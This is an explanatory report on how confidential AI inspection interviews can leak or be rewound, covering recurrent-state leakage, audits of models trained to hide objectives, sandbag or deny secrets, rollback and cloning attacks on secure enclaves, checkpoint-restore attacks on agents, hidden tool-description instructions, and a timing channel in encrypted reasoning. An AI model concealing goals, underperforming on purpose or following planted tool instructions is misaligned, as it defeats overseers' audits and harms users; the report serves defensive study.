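In some newer models, some layers keep a fixed-size block of numbers, called a recurrent state, instead of a separate entry for each token. The model updates this block with every token. Methods that match tokens one by one don't work on it, because each number mixes contributions from many tokens.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested whether private facts can still be recovered after a conversation is mixed into a model's recurrent state. They wrote conversations for invented people, each with one of four private conditions, and trained a simple classifier to predict the condition from the state of a small Qwen model. The classifier used fewer than 0.2% of the numbers in the state, in a coarse form. In two runs, each tested on 128 people who were not in the training data, it was right for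 84% and 89% of them.

In another test, the conversation moved on to public topics for 24 turns. The same classifier, without retraining, was still right for 54 of 128 people. It was right for 27 in matched conversations from which Fu and colleagues had removed the original condition. An inspector therefore can't assume that an hour of small talk at the end of an interview has overwritten her questions. Fu and colleagues recommend clearing or recomputing the state between sessions.

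They also recovered private information without copying the state. They ran one step of the model's calculation on a small circuit board and measured the power it used. From this they identified the condition for 51 of 64 new people, compared with 18 of 64 when they replaced the private state with public numbers. This took many repeated runs on a device they controlled. On a shared commercial GPU, they used an ordinary user account to estimate people's ages from the power readings. The average error was 9.6 years, only slightly better than the 11.3 years from always guessing the median. But the operator of a sealed machine usually controls its power supply, so a seal that protects only the memory may not be enough.

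### Notes in a memory file

A memory file is usually ordinary text, so an operator with access can read it. It may contain less than the transcript, since it includes only what the model or its software wrote down. But the company would still learn everything it wanted to know from a note such as "Inspector asked about failed brake tests; I confirmed the instruction."

Notes also tend to last longer than a cache. Fu and colleagues mention that ChatGPT began remembering personal details in 2024 and drawing on earlier chats in 2025. They also cite a 2026 leak in which one misconfigured server exposed hundreds of millions of messages between people and AI assistants.

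### Secrets trained into the weights

If the company trains the model on the interview, the weights may carry a trace of it. That trace matters mainly to someone who has the trained weights but not the transcript, such as a thief or a firm that later hosts the model. Researchers have studied a similar problem by training models to know something and conceal it, then asking auditors to uncover it.

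*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an early contest whose target was a model that secretly pursued high scores from the system that rated its answers during training. Three of the four human teams discovered this, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of secret-keeping model. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second gives advice suited to a user of one sex while denying that it knows the user's sex. The third follows coded instructions in its prompt and refuses to reveal them. A smaller model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret with help from various techniques.

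The best technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This technique and a similar one, in which the model continues the user's side of the conversation, let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time with the second and third kinds of model. Almost no technique recovered the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly.

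Techniques that examine activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret doesn't appear in the activations. In an earlier version of the experiment, these techniques had worked unrealistically well on the secret word because the training data contained little else. The team then added ten times as much unrelated conversation.

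Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, later trained a model to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. On the same tests, it found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that used activations. It found the coded instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier one.

*AuditBench* is a larger test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into the models in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right.

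| What the investigator could use, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many openings of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote many beginnings of replies | 51.6% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool hurt results because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The five tools that used the model's internals raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average for the models easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Someone with the weights can use every tool in the table, whereas a commercial service may not let customers write the beginning of a reply or have the model continue the user's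 messages.

Some of the models praised the work of researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the investigator had such a model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, like those in its training conversations. A model trained on many inspection transcripts might produce an inspector's questions in the same way.

Human auditors with access to a model's internals can also fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities in tests. After 160 hours, the team was right about one model. It was right about two once it could also train the models, although a single worked example was enough to bring out the full ability of those that were hiding it.

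Researchers planted all these secrets for their experiments. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead used Qwen3 models, which their developer had trained to conceal what they knew about politically sensitive topics. Writing the beginning of the model's reply again worked well, as did showing the model a few example answers or training it further to be honest.

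### A trained secret and a single conversation

A secret trained into the weights is very different from something a model received once. Cywiński and colleagues used 300 conversations to teach a model its secret word, 500 examples to teach it the user's sex, and 43,000 to teach it to follow coded instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 conversations or 40,000 documents for each behaviour. Many of the model's answers also depend on such a secret, so an auditor has many chances to notice it.

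If the company added the transcript of a single interview to a training set of a million documents, the weights would change a little, but these experiments don't show whether anyone could recover the conversation. Their success rates are more relevant to the inspector's own task, because the same techniques might help her discover whether the company had used thousands of examples to train the model to leave out failed tests.

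The coded instructions are the closest match to an overheard remark, because they reach the model in its prompt. Training taught the model to decode and conceal such instructions, but each specific instruction existed only in the context. The auditor still extracted them more than 90% of the time. An inspector therefore shouldn't rely on telling the model to keep their conversation secret. If the interview is still in the context when the company's engineers next use the model, they may be able to extract it by writing the beginning of the model's reply. Deleting the context and the cache removes that risk.

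### What memory costs

Deleting everything can remove a way for the inspector to detect rewinding. Suppose that at the end of Monday's interview she gives the model a random code, 40718, to keep in its notes, and on Thursday she asks for it. If the model doesn't have the code, she knows that someone has restored an older state or removed the note. A model without memory would treat every session as the first, and neither it nor she would have any sign that the company had rewound it.

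The model can't detect a rewind on its own. If the company restores the notes along with everything else, they are consistent with the rest of the model's state. The model can find the gap only by comparing the notes with something the company didn't rewind, such as the inspector's record.

The company may be able to read whatever the model keeps for this purpose. Full notes would let the inspector return to a contradiction from Monday's interview, but they would also reveal the interview to the company. A fingerprint of the transcript, which is a short number computed from the text, can also expose the interview. If the company can narrow the interview down to 2,000 possible transcripts, it can compute the fingerprint of each in less than a second and see which one matches. The random code is better because it is unrelated to what the inspector asked.

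Even the code works only if the company can't edit the notes. Otherwise, the company can restore Sunday's state, copy 40718 into the notes, and on Thursday claim that the model's memory is unbroken. A sealed machine could prevent that edit by encrypting the notes with a key that never leaves the machine, but the company could still replace the current notes with an old encrypted copy.

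## Secure enclaves rolled back or run twice

A secure enclave does not, on its own, stop its operator from replacing its encrypted saved data with an old copy or starting the same program twice. Most defences need help from someone the operator doesn't control.

### What an enclave hides

With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the operator's operating system loads a program into a protected area of memory, and the processor then blocks other software from reading or changing that area. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine in a similar way, even from the hypervisor that runs it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel plans to drop SGX in favour of TDX after its upcoming server chips but will support existing machines into the early 2030s. Most research on copied enclaves concerns SGX, but Wilde, Gruel and colleagues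 (2024), in *The Forking Way*, expect their findings to apply to other types of enclave because they have similar limitations.

Before sending an enclave any secrets, an inspector checks its attestation, which contains a signed fingerprint of the program's code. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, points out that this proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. The attestation also doesn't show how many copies of that code are running.

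An enclave loses the contents of its memory when the power goes off, so it has to save its state on the operator's disk. It first seals the state by encrypting it with a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and the program's fingerprint, and it adds a check value that exposes any tampering. A different program, or the same program on another machine, gets a different key. Opening a sealed file correctly therefore confirms that the same program wrote it on the same machine, but not that it is the latest version. Last Monday's file opens just as well as today's, and the operator's software controls which one the enclave receives.

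### One saved state, two different inputs

Wilde and colleagues explain both attacks with a simple model. An enclave starts in state s₀ and receives two inputs, i₁ and then i₂. The program f computes each new state from the previous state and the input:

s₁ = f(s₀, i₁)

s₂ = f(s₁, i₂)

Suppose the enclave runs a language model that may answer only one question. State s₀ includes the note "one answer left". Input i₁ is a question about failed tests, and i₂ is a question about overtime. After answering i₁, the enclave saves s₁, which includes the note "no answers left", and it rejects i₂.

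In a rollback attack, the operator lets the enclave answer i₁ and save s₁. He then restarts it and supplies the old file containing s₀. The enclave has one answer left again, so it answers i₂ and moves to the state f(s₀, i₂).

In a cloning attack, he starts a second instance of the enclave while the first is still in s₀. He sends i₁ to one instance and i₂ to the other, and gets both answers:

first instance: f(s₀, i₁)

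second instance: f(s₀, i₂)

This time he hasn't used an old file. When each instance opened s₀, it was the latest state.

SGX limits cloning by preventing the operator from copying a running enclave's memory or opening a sealed file on a different machine. But he can start as many instances of an enclave on one machine as it has room for, and they can all open the same sealed files. If an inspector gives a secret key to one instance and that instance seals it to disk, the others can read it too. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) report in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* that Intel acknowledges there is no way to tell such instances apart.

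### A survey of 72 programs

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 programs that use SGX, taken from two public lists. They left out libraries, frameworks, demonstrations of attacks, and projects without documentation. For each remaining program, they read the paper that introduced it and checked whether it sealed its state. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023), an earlier report on the same survey, adds that they analysed the source code when it was available. They counted a program as vulnerable only if an attacker could exploit the enclave's state in a meaningful way, so merely interrupting the service did not count.

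Cloning worked against 14 of the 72. Eleven of these had no protection against forks. Seven never sealed their state, so they couldn't be rolled back because there was no old file to restore, but they could still be cloned. Databases were the most vulnerable, at nine out of 14.

The attacks took three forms:

- Five databases kept essential information only in memory. The operator could connect two customers to separate instances, so that neither saw the other's changes.
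- Seven programs saved their state. The operator could start two instances from the same file and end up with two valid files that disagreed.
- Two programs hid which user had made which request by mixing many users' requests together. The operator could give each user a private instance and watch which request came out of it.

An inspector who tried to hide among ordinary customers by using a mixing program could lose her cover in the same way.

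The survey lists none of its seven machine-learning programs as vulnerable to cloning. This offers little reassurance for a private interview, because an operator can question a second copy of a model without corrupting its records or deceiving its other users.

### Why counters did not stop the clones

Three of the 14 vulnerable programs had a working defence against rollback. They used a monotonic counter, a number stored in hardware that can go up but never down. An enclave raises the counter when it saves its state to a file and includes the new value in that file. After a restart, it compares the file's value with the counter and rejects the file if it is old.

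BI-SGX, a service that lets researchers run calculations on other people's private data, shows how cloning gets around this. A researcher asks for a record by number. In the original design, the operating system could supply the wrong record, because the sealed file didn't include the number. Other researchers proposed using the counter's value as the record number and sealing it inside the file. Briongos and colleagues describe an attack on that repaired design. If the counter starts at 40, it goes as follows:

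1. The operator starts two instances and gives each a different record.
2. One instance raises the counter to 41. The operator pauses it until the other has raised the counter to 42.
3. He lets both continue. Each reads the counter and gets 42.
4. Each seals its own record as number 42.

When a researcher later asks for record 42, the operator can supply whichever he prefers, and the enclave will accept it.

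A counter reveals when an enclave has been given an old file, but clones can all start from the newest one. Briongos and Soriente point out that this works only if both instances are running between the same two saves. If the second instance starts after the first has saved a new state, the counter forces it to continue from that state.

Their tool, CloneBuster, detects instances that run at the same time. Each instance repeatedly fills an agreed part of the processor's cache (its small, fast memory) and measures how long it takes to read the data back. A clone uses the same part of the cache and pushes the data out, which makes reading slower. In tests, CloneBuster scored up to 0.999 on a scale where 1 means no missed clones and no false alarms, and it slowed programs by at most 4%. CloneBuster and a counter together defend against both rollback and cloning without an outside party.

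### Keeping track of the latest state

Other defences store evidence of the latest state somewhere the operator can't reset. All of them still depend on the enclave's hardware.

| Where the evidence is | Restored old state | Two instances at once | Whom the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | Prevents it | Not stopped by a simple counter | The counter's manufacturer |
| Group of machines | Prevents it | Prevents it | Enough of the machines, and whoever sets up the group |
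| Outside service | Prevents it | Prevents it | The service |
| Public ledger that records each new state | Prevents it | Prevents it | Enough of the ledger's participants |
| Clients' own records | Detects it | Detects it if the clients' histories differ | The other clients |

According to *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), the counters that came with SGX were slow, going up no more than 20 times a second, and constant use wore them out. If the counter went up once per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take at least 50 seconds. Counters have also become hard to get. Intel said in a 2021 support article that its SGX development kit for Linux lacked the counter functions and that some cloud companies used a separate security chip instead.

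*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) explains that if the machine crashes after raising the counter but before saving the new state, the enclave can't distinguish the crash from a rollback. A counter also ties the enclave to one machine, so moving the enclave to another requires a trusted party.

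PALÆMON, the system in *Trust Management as a Service*, reduces wear on the counter by using it only at startup and shutdown. At startup, it checks that the counter matches the number in its database, then raises the counter. The two numbers differ until the program shuts down properly and updates the database. A second instance started in the meantime would detect the mismatch and exit, as would a legitimate restart after a crash.

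Some manufacturers could build the protection into the machine itself. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) adds it to the trusted firmware of enclaves intended for cars and small connected devices. The addition took about 160 lines of code and slowed programs by less than 1.5%. It was designed for small amounts of state, not for a server running a large language model.

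### Groups of machines and outside services

A group of machines can serve as the counter. In systems such as ROTE and Nimble, the group doesn't need to receive the state itself. In the method that *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes, the enclave computes a fingerprint of each file, combines the fingerprints into one, adds the counter's value, and signs the result. After a restart, the enclave checks a file from the operator's disk against the latest signed record.

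Suppose five machines store these records, and the enclave must reach four of them every time it saves or restarts. Any two sets of four share at least three machines, so if the operator rolls back two, the enclave will still reach at least one with the latest record when it restarts. If the enclave needed to reach only three, two sets might share just one machine, and rolling back that machine could hide the latest state. Requiring four is safer but less reliable, because the enclave can't save anything when two machines are down. The arrangement doesn't help an inspector if the operator owns all five machines.

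In ROTE, the machines in the group also run enclaves, so an operator could clone the group during setup. Briongos and Soriente explain that ROTE relies on a trusted administrator at this stage, and that a later system, Narrator, uses a blockchain instead.

*TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi and Chockler, 2025) presents a design for storage shared by a group of machines that may themselves be rolled back. It needs neither hardware counters nor disks that keep their data through a power cut. It tolerates any number of the machines rolling back over time, provided this doesn't happen too often. That condition is reasonable for accidents, but a hostile operator can roll back the machines he controls as often as he likes.

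In a simpler design, the enclave contacts a single outside service for every request, and the service confirms which state is the latest. Brandenburger and colleagues object that this delays every request and makes the enclave depend on one service, which may fail. Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023), in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*, use leases, which are permissions that expire, to control how many instances may run. If a service grants only one lease at a time, a second instance has to wait.

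### Public ledgers

Some enclaves use a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain. Wilde and colleagues studied 29 such systems and found three ways of using the blockchain. After a restart, an enclave can rebuild its state by reprocessing every entry. It can label each answer with the number of the latest block it has processed, leaving the customer to check that the number is current. Or it can record a fingerprint of every new state on the blockchain, which accepts only one successor to each state.

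With block numbers, a careless customer may accept an old answer. Recording every state is safer but slow, because Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every ten minutes. That delay might be tolerable once per interview question, but not once per token. The enclave also needs to reach at least one honest computer that reports the latest block, but the operator controls the enclave's network cable. On ledgers like Bitcoin's, two versions of the latest entries can temporarily coexist, and an operator could show a different version to each clone.

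A ledger doesn't help if the enclave's software doesn't check it for some requests. Wilde and colleagues found flaws in three working blockchain systems. In one of them, Phala, an operator could run two instances of a program at the same address and choose which one answered a customer's query, so the customer could get an outdated answer. They reported the flaws to all three developers and suggested repairs.

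### Clients who compare histories

Customers can also keep the records themselves. In LCM, a system built by Brandenburger and colleagues, each client stores a small amount of information about the requests the enclave has processed. Suppose two inspectors, Alice and Bob, share one enclave. It completes Alice's seventh request, and the operator then restores its state to just after the fifth. When Alice returns, her record doesn't match the enclave's, so she knows something is wrong.

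The operator could connect Bob to a separate clone from then on. LCM guarantees that one of the inspectors will notice if the operator ever merges the two histories, and a phone call between Alice and Bob would also expose him. Alice can also use LCM to learn when most of the other clients have seen the effects of her request, which rules out a clone that serves only her.

In database tests, an SGX enclave with LCM ran at 72% to 98% of the speed of one without it. The clients have to trust one another, since a dishonest client could support the operator's version of events. An inspector working alone can still check that an enclave has a record of her previous visits, but she can't learn what outputs anyone else has received from it.

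Comparing histories also does not detect an attack on programs that make random choices. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a lottery that runs in an enclave. The operator starts several copies from the latest state, gives them all the same genuine inputs, and publishes only the result he likes, so every client sees one consistent history. With a sealed language model, an operator could send the inspector's question to ten instances and forward just one of the encrypted replies. He couldn't read them, but he could pick the shortest, which might reveal the least.

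An enclave can give each running instance its own identity by creating a new pair of keys every time it starts and never saving the private one. The inspector chooses one instance, encrypts her question with its public key, and accepts only replies signed by that instance. The other instances can't read the question. These temporary identities don't prevent rollback if the enclave saves its state, and somebody has to keep a record of which public key belongs to the chosen instance.

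### A key share for every step

Today a machine often needs an outside party's approval only at the start. In NVIDIA's scheme, for example, the machine typically passes attestation once and then runs without further approval.

A stronger design would make the enclave ask permission for every step. The version here is original and not based on a published system. A keeper, who could be the inspector or someone she trusts, holds part of the key to each saved state. The enclave encrypts the state with a key that it splits into two shares, neither of which is any use alone. It seals one share on the operator's disk and sends the other to the keeper. To move on from s₀, they do the following:

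1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and asks for the keeper's share of s₀. It includes an attestation of its code and temporary public key, and a fingerprint of the input i₁.
2. The keeper checks the attestation and confirms that s₀ is unused. She records s₀ as used with i₁, then sends her share, encrypted so that only this instance can read it.
3. The enclave opens s₀ and processes i₁. It saves s₁ under a new key, sends the keeper her share of that key, and only then releases its reply.

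If the operator restores s₀ and tries i₂, the keeper refuses to provide her share because s₀ has already been used. If he starts two instances from s₀, she provides her share only to the first that requests it. The design prevents both attacks as long as nobody can rewind the keeper's records and the enclave uses each share for only one input.

A crash after step 2 would make s₀ unusable before s₁ exists. The keeper could make an exception and release the share again, but only for i₁. An operator could then fake crashes to collect different replies. To prevent this, the enclave should compute its random numbers from the state and the input, as the resettable smart cards did, and do its additions in a fixed order, so that the repeated step gives the same reply.

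If each request to the keeper adds 50 milliseconds, one request per question would hardly be noticeable, but one per token would add 50 seconds to a 1,000-token reply. The model also stops whenever the keeper is offline. She can't read the interview with her share alone, but she could allow a fork by releasing the share twice.

### What an outside record cannot stop

The keeper controls which copy counts as the real one. If the company already has readable copies of the weights and s₀, it can load them onto another computer and calculate f(s₀, i₂) without asking her. This copy can't get the next share or continue the official record, and nobody who checks that record would accept its output as coming from the live system.

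That is enough protection if a fork does harm only when others accept it. For example, someone who clones an electronic wallet gains nothing if shops reject the second payment. But an operator who wants to know what a model would tell an inspector can question a copy in private and then delete it, without needing anyone else to accept it. The same applies to AI agents with memory when the operator can read that memory.

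Releasing a key share only once doesn't help if the recipient can copy it. The design works because the enclave prevents the operator from accessing either its share or the opened state. Detection has a similar limit, because an operator who gets readable answers from a clone still has them when inspectors later compare records.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published several ways to defeat the seal with a small device that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to how the processor encrypts memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted output, so an attacker who watches or manipulates that output can eventually extract secrets, including keys. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on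 a protected virtual machine on the main processor.

Neither manufacturer promised a fix. Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind were out of scope. AMD gave the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it had no plans for a fix.

In the *DDRop* attack of September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a device that silently discards data on its way to encrypted memory. The processor later reads the old data as if it were current, because the encryption doesn't show when data was written. An operator could therefore return part of a running enclave to an earlier state without restarting it, and a defence that checks for old data only at startup wouldn't detect this.

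SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device costs under 200 dollars. The attacker also needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. On Intel's TDX, the attack gave the researchers full control of a protected virtual machine and let them forge attestations. Its effect on AMD's system was more limited. Both manufacturers again replied that their products aren't meant to withstand someone with physical access.

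*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. That reassures a customer who trusts the cloud company's guards, but in private oversight the guards may work for the operator. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists the party that houses the machine among those a customer has to trust not to tamper with the chip, and in an inspection this may be the party the inspector suspects. An inspector who relies on an enclave therefore needs some control over the building as well. The same applies to AI evaluations that run in enclaves.

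Physical security isn't always enough to protect an enclave, because some attacks use only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents one such attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. A malicious hypervisor diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, so the system passes its startup checks without setting up important memory protections. The hypervisor can then read and change the protected memory or forge attestations.

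An inspector may also connect to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into connections that combine attestation with TLS. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine server's attestation while diverting the client's encrypted data to a compromised machine. One broken enclave elsewhere could therefore expose an interview that the inspector believes is taking place on a sound one.

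If an operator extracts the sealing key next year, he can also open every old state he saved this year. The key-share design would prevent this if the keeper had deleted her shares and the enclave had erased its copies before the attack.

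## AI agents restored from a checkpoint

Rolling back an enclave takes some effort, but rewinding is an advertised feature of AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by sending emails, paying bills or running code. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The model then decides what to do next. After an hour, the agent's state may include a long history, dozens of tool results, its own notes, and passwords or approvals it has collected.

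Agent software regularly saves this state in a checkpoint, so that a crash at step 40 doesn't send the agent back to step 1. A user can also return to step 20 and try a different approach. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions such features in LangGraph and Google's ADK, two toolkits for building agents, and in the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code.

Restoring a checkpoint erases the messages, tool results and notes that the agent has added since the checkpoint was saved. It doesn't undo anything the agent has done outside its own state, such as sending an email.

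### A payment made twice

Zheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and a garbled reply crashes the agent. The software restores the agent from a checkpoint saved before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it makes up another reference number and pays Bob again.

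Banks commonly catch repeated requests by rejecting a reference number they have already seen. This works when an ordinary program retries, because it sends the same request. A language model writes the request again from scratch with a new number, which makes it look like a new payment. This is the opposite of the smart card's problem, which came from using the same random number again after a reset. The software around the model could prevent the duplicate payment by computing the reference from details of the task, such as "order 77, first payment".

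Zheng and colleagues tested this problem by running Claude Code with a Qwen model against a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. They placed each checkpoint just before an irreversible action. All 10 restored runs repeated the action, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. Ten runs of one model can't give a precise rate (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 69% to 100%), but the contrast leaves little doubt that restoring the checkpoint caused the repeated actions.

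They also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar faults in all 12 agent toolkits and assistants they surveyed. None of the 12 guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

### A spent approval that works again

In the first example, an outsider deliberately causes the crash. Zheng and colleagues also consider an employee who is allowed to use the rewind feature. A customer asks for her data to be deleted, and the employee gives the task to an agent, which obtains a single-use approval from his manager and deletes the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after it received the approval. The agent again holds an approval that it has no record of using, and he tells it to delete a different customer's data.

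A server that checks only whether the approval's signature is genuine accepts a reused approval, and both attempts against such a server succeeded. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Naming the first customer in the approval would also have protected the second customer, provided the server checked the name.

An inspector could face the same attack. If she gives the company's agent a single-use code to fetch one file from her archive, the company can rewind the agent and have it present the code again for another file. She can prevent this by keeping the list of used codes on her own server, where the rewind doesn't affect it.

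Budgets and other permissions need similar treatment when an operator copies an agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that if an agent may spend 100 units and two copies each inherit that limit, together they can spend 200. In their system, a fork divides the remaining budget between the copies, so an agent that has spent 60 of its 100 units could give two successors 20 each. If its operator restores it to an earlier version, it counts as a new agent with a new number and doesn't get the 60 back.

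Zhu and Wang prove that these rules hold if every protected action has to pass through a checker outside the agent. The rules can't reverse an action that has already happened, and they don't restrain a copy that only answers its operator's questions.

### Comparing new actions with a log

*ACRFence* is also the name of the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose. It would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log:

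- If the agent tries to pay Bob the same 500 dollars under a new reference number, the system returns the bank's recorded reply without paying again.
- If the agent tries to pay someone else, the system blocks the payment and shows the earlier one. The payment can go ahead only as part of an explicitly declared new branch.
- If the agent is about to use a spent approval, the system tells it so beforehand.

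Zheng and colleagues have not built this system. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a request or be deliberately deceived. For instance, a second payment of 500 dollars to Bob might be a duplicate or next month's rent. The log also has to be stored where the person rewinding the agent can't rewind it too.

### True results from the wrong moment

A restored agent may also receive information that was true when recorded but no longer applies. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TRAP* by giving agents genuine tool results from other tasks. In one example, an agent that should cancel order 2941 receives the status of order 1837 and cancels 1837 instead.

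Across eight models, three agent toolkits and seven kinds of task, an average of 65% of runs ended with something wrong in the simulated system. The failure rate varied little by toolkit but greatly by model. Claude Opus 5 failed in about 2% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about 97%. Zhi and colleagues misdirected results on purpose, so these rates show how often a misdirected result leads to failure, but not how often results are misdirected in normal use.

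Software checks that tied each result to its task and current situation removed these errors in the settings tested. If those checks are missing, a company could mislead an inspector without falsifying anything. Suppose the agent looked up the brake tests on Monday and found that all had passed, but two tests failed on Wednesday. If the company gives the agent Monday's result on Thursday, the agent may mistakenly tell the inspector that all the tests passed.

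### Keeping the latest fingerprint elsewhere

Running the agent in an enclave does not solve this by itself. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) say that protected hardware needs additional mechanisms to resist rollback. They also compared seven designs that use protected hardware for language models or agents, and found that four partly ensured freshness and three did not ensure it at all. Freshness here means that attestations, delegated permissions and returned results are current, so the count doesn't directly measure protection against old memory files.

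In *ELEPHANTAGENT*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a mechanism for agents. In their main example, an agent's memory file lists which service may review confidential code. The first version includes an outside company, and the second removes it. An attacker restores the first version, and the agent sends confidential code to a company that is no longer allowed to see it.

A filter for malicious text won't flag the old file, because it was a legitimate instruction when someone wrote it. As with an enclave's sealed file, a valid signature doesn't show that the file is the latest version. Rolling back the disk also rolls back any fingerprint stored on it, so it still matches the old file.

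ElephantAgent keeps the fingerprint in a ledger on other machines, which run a replicated service inside enclaves. A guard program in the agent's own enclave handles each request from the user as follows:

1. The guard computes a fingerprint of the agent's tool descriptions, instructions, conversation history and protected notes.
2. It asks the ledger for the latest fingerprint and includes a fresh random number, which the ledger has to sign along with its answer. An attacker therefore can't substitute an old answer.
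3. If the fingerprints differ, the guard stops. If they match, the agent carries out the request.
4. The guard works out what the agent's new state will be and records its fingerprint in the ledger. Only then does it update the agent's saved state.

Before the last step, the guard also saves an encrypted note of the planned update. If the machine crashes, the guard compares this note with the ledger to decide whether to finish the update or discard it.

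Jin and colleagues compared ElephantAgent with five other defences against two attacks. In one, the provider of a tool changed its description after the user had approved it, adding hidden instructions to leak data. In the other, the attacker restored the old memory file. The table gives the number of trials, out of 10, in which confidential text leaked.

| Defence | Changed tool description | Restored old memory |
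|---|---|---|
| None added | 5 | 10 |
| Signed memory entries | 10 | 10 |
| Consistency check on memories by a language model | 10 | 7 |
| Stored fingerprints of approved tools | 0 | 10 |
| Checks on where information may flow | 0 | 10 |
| Filtering of tool results | 8 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | 0 | 0 |

They also made 140 attempts to defeat ElephantAgent itself, for example with a fake ledger or a crash in the middle of an update, but all failed. In 50 coding trials, the protected agent completed every task and took 2% to 7% longer than without the protection, after adjusting for variations in the model's response time.

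The developers ran these tests themselves, with one model, and an inspector would need more than the tests provide. The language model ran on DeepSeek's servers, and Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't control it. If the inspected company runs the model, it can read what the guard sends the model and ask a copy other questions. The ledger also needs to be on machines the company doesn't control.

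The guard doesn't check ordinary working files, either, because other programs constantly change them. In another 10 trials, Jin and colleagues altered such a file between two requests, and the guard let the agent continue every time. A log of brake tests could easily be this kind of file.

ElephantAgent also doesn't prevent Bob's second payment. If the agent crashes after the bank pays but before the guard records the new state, the agent may pay again. Jin and colleagues leave this to safeguards at the tool, such as reference numbers that stay the same when a program retries.

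### Hidden reasoning in the customer's hands

With some commercial models, the customer stores part of the state. Many current models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026), companies hide this text mainly to stop competitors from using it to train cheaper models. But the model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, and some customers use services that store nothing between requests.

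The company therefore encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's computer, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. This resembles an enclave's sealed file with the roles reversed. The customer can't read the encrypted reasoning or change it without being detected, but can keep an old copy and send it again.

The cryptographer Matthew Green tried this in May 2026 and described the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* on Cryptography Engineering. When he changed a block, the service returned an error. When he resent an old block unchanged, both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted it, even in a different session and account. OpenAI also accepted blocks produced by another of its models, but Anthropic generally didn't.

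Most of the blocks had no visible effect when they were sent again. But in one test, a model reasoned about a social security number in one session, and the number then appeared unprompted in a new session on another account. Green concluded that each company probably used a single key for all its customers' blocks. He had little success getting models to reveal secrets they had been told to withhold.

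Green also found a leak that better encryption wouldn't fix. The length of a block and the time the model takes to answer both show roughly how much it reasoned. Green told the model to do much more work when a secret bit was 1 than when it was 0, so he could infer the bit without reading the reasoning. An inspector who hides the text of an interview should therefore also hide how long each reply took.

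OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce his results, and he sent his test programs too late. Anthropic saw no security problem but said it might add a warning to its instructions for developers.

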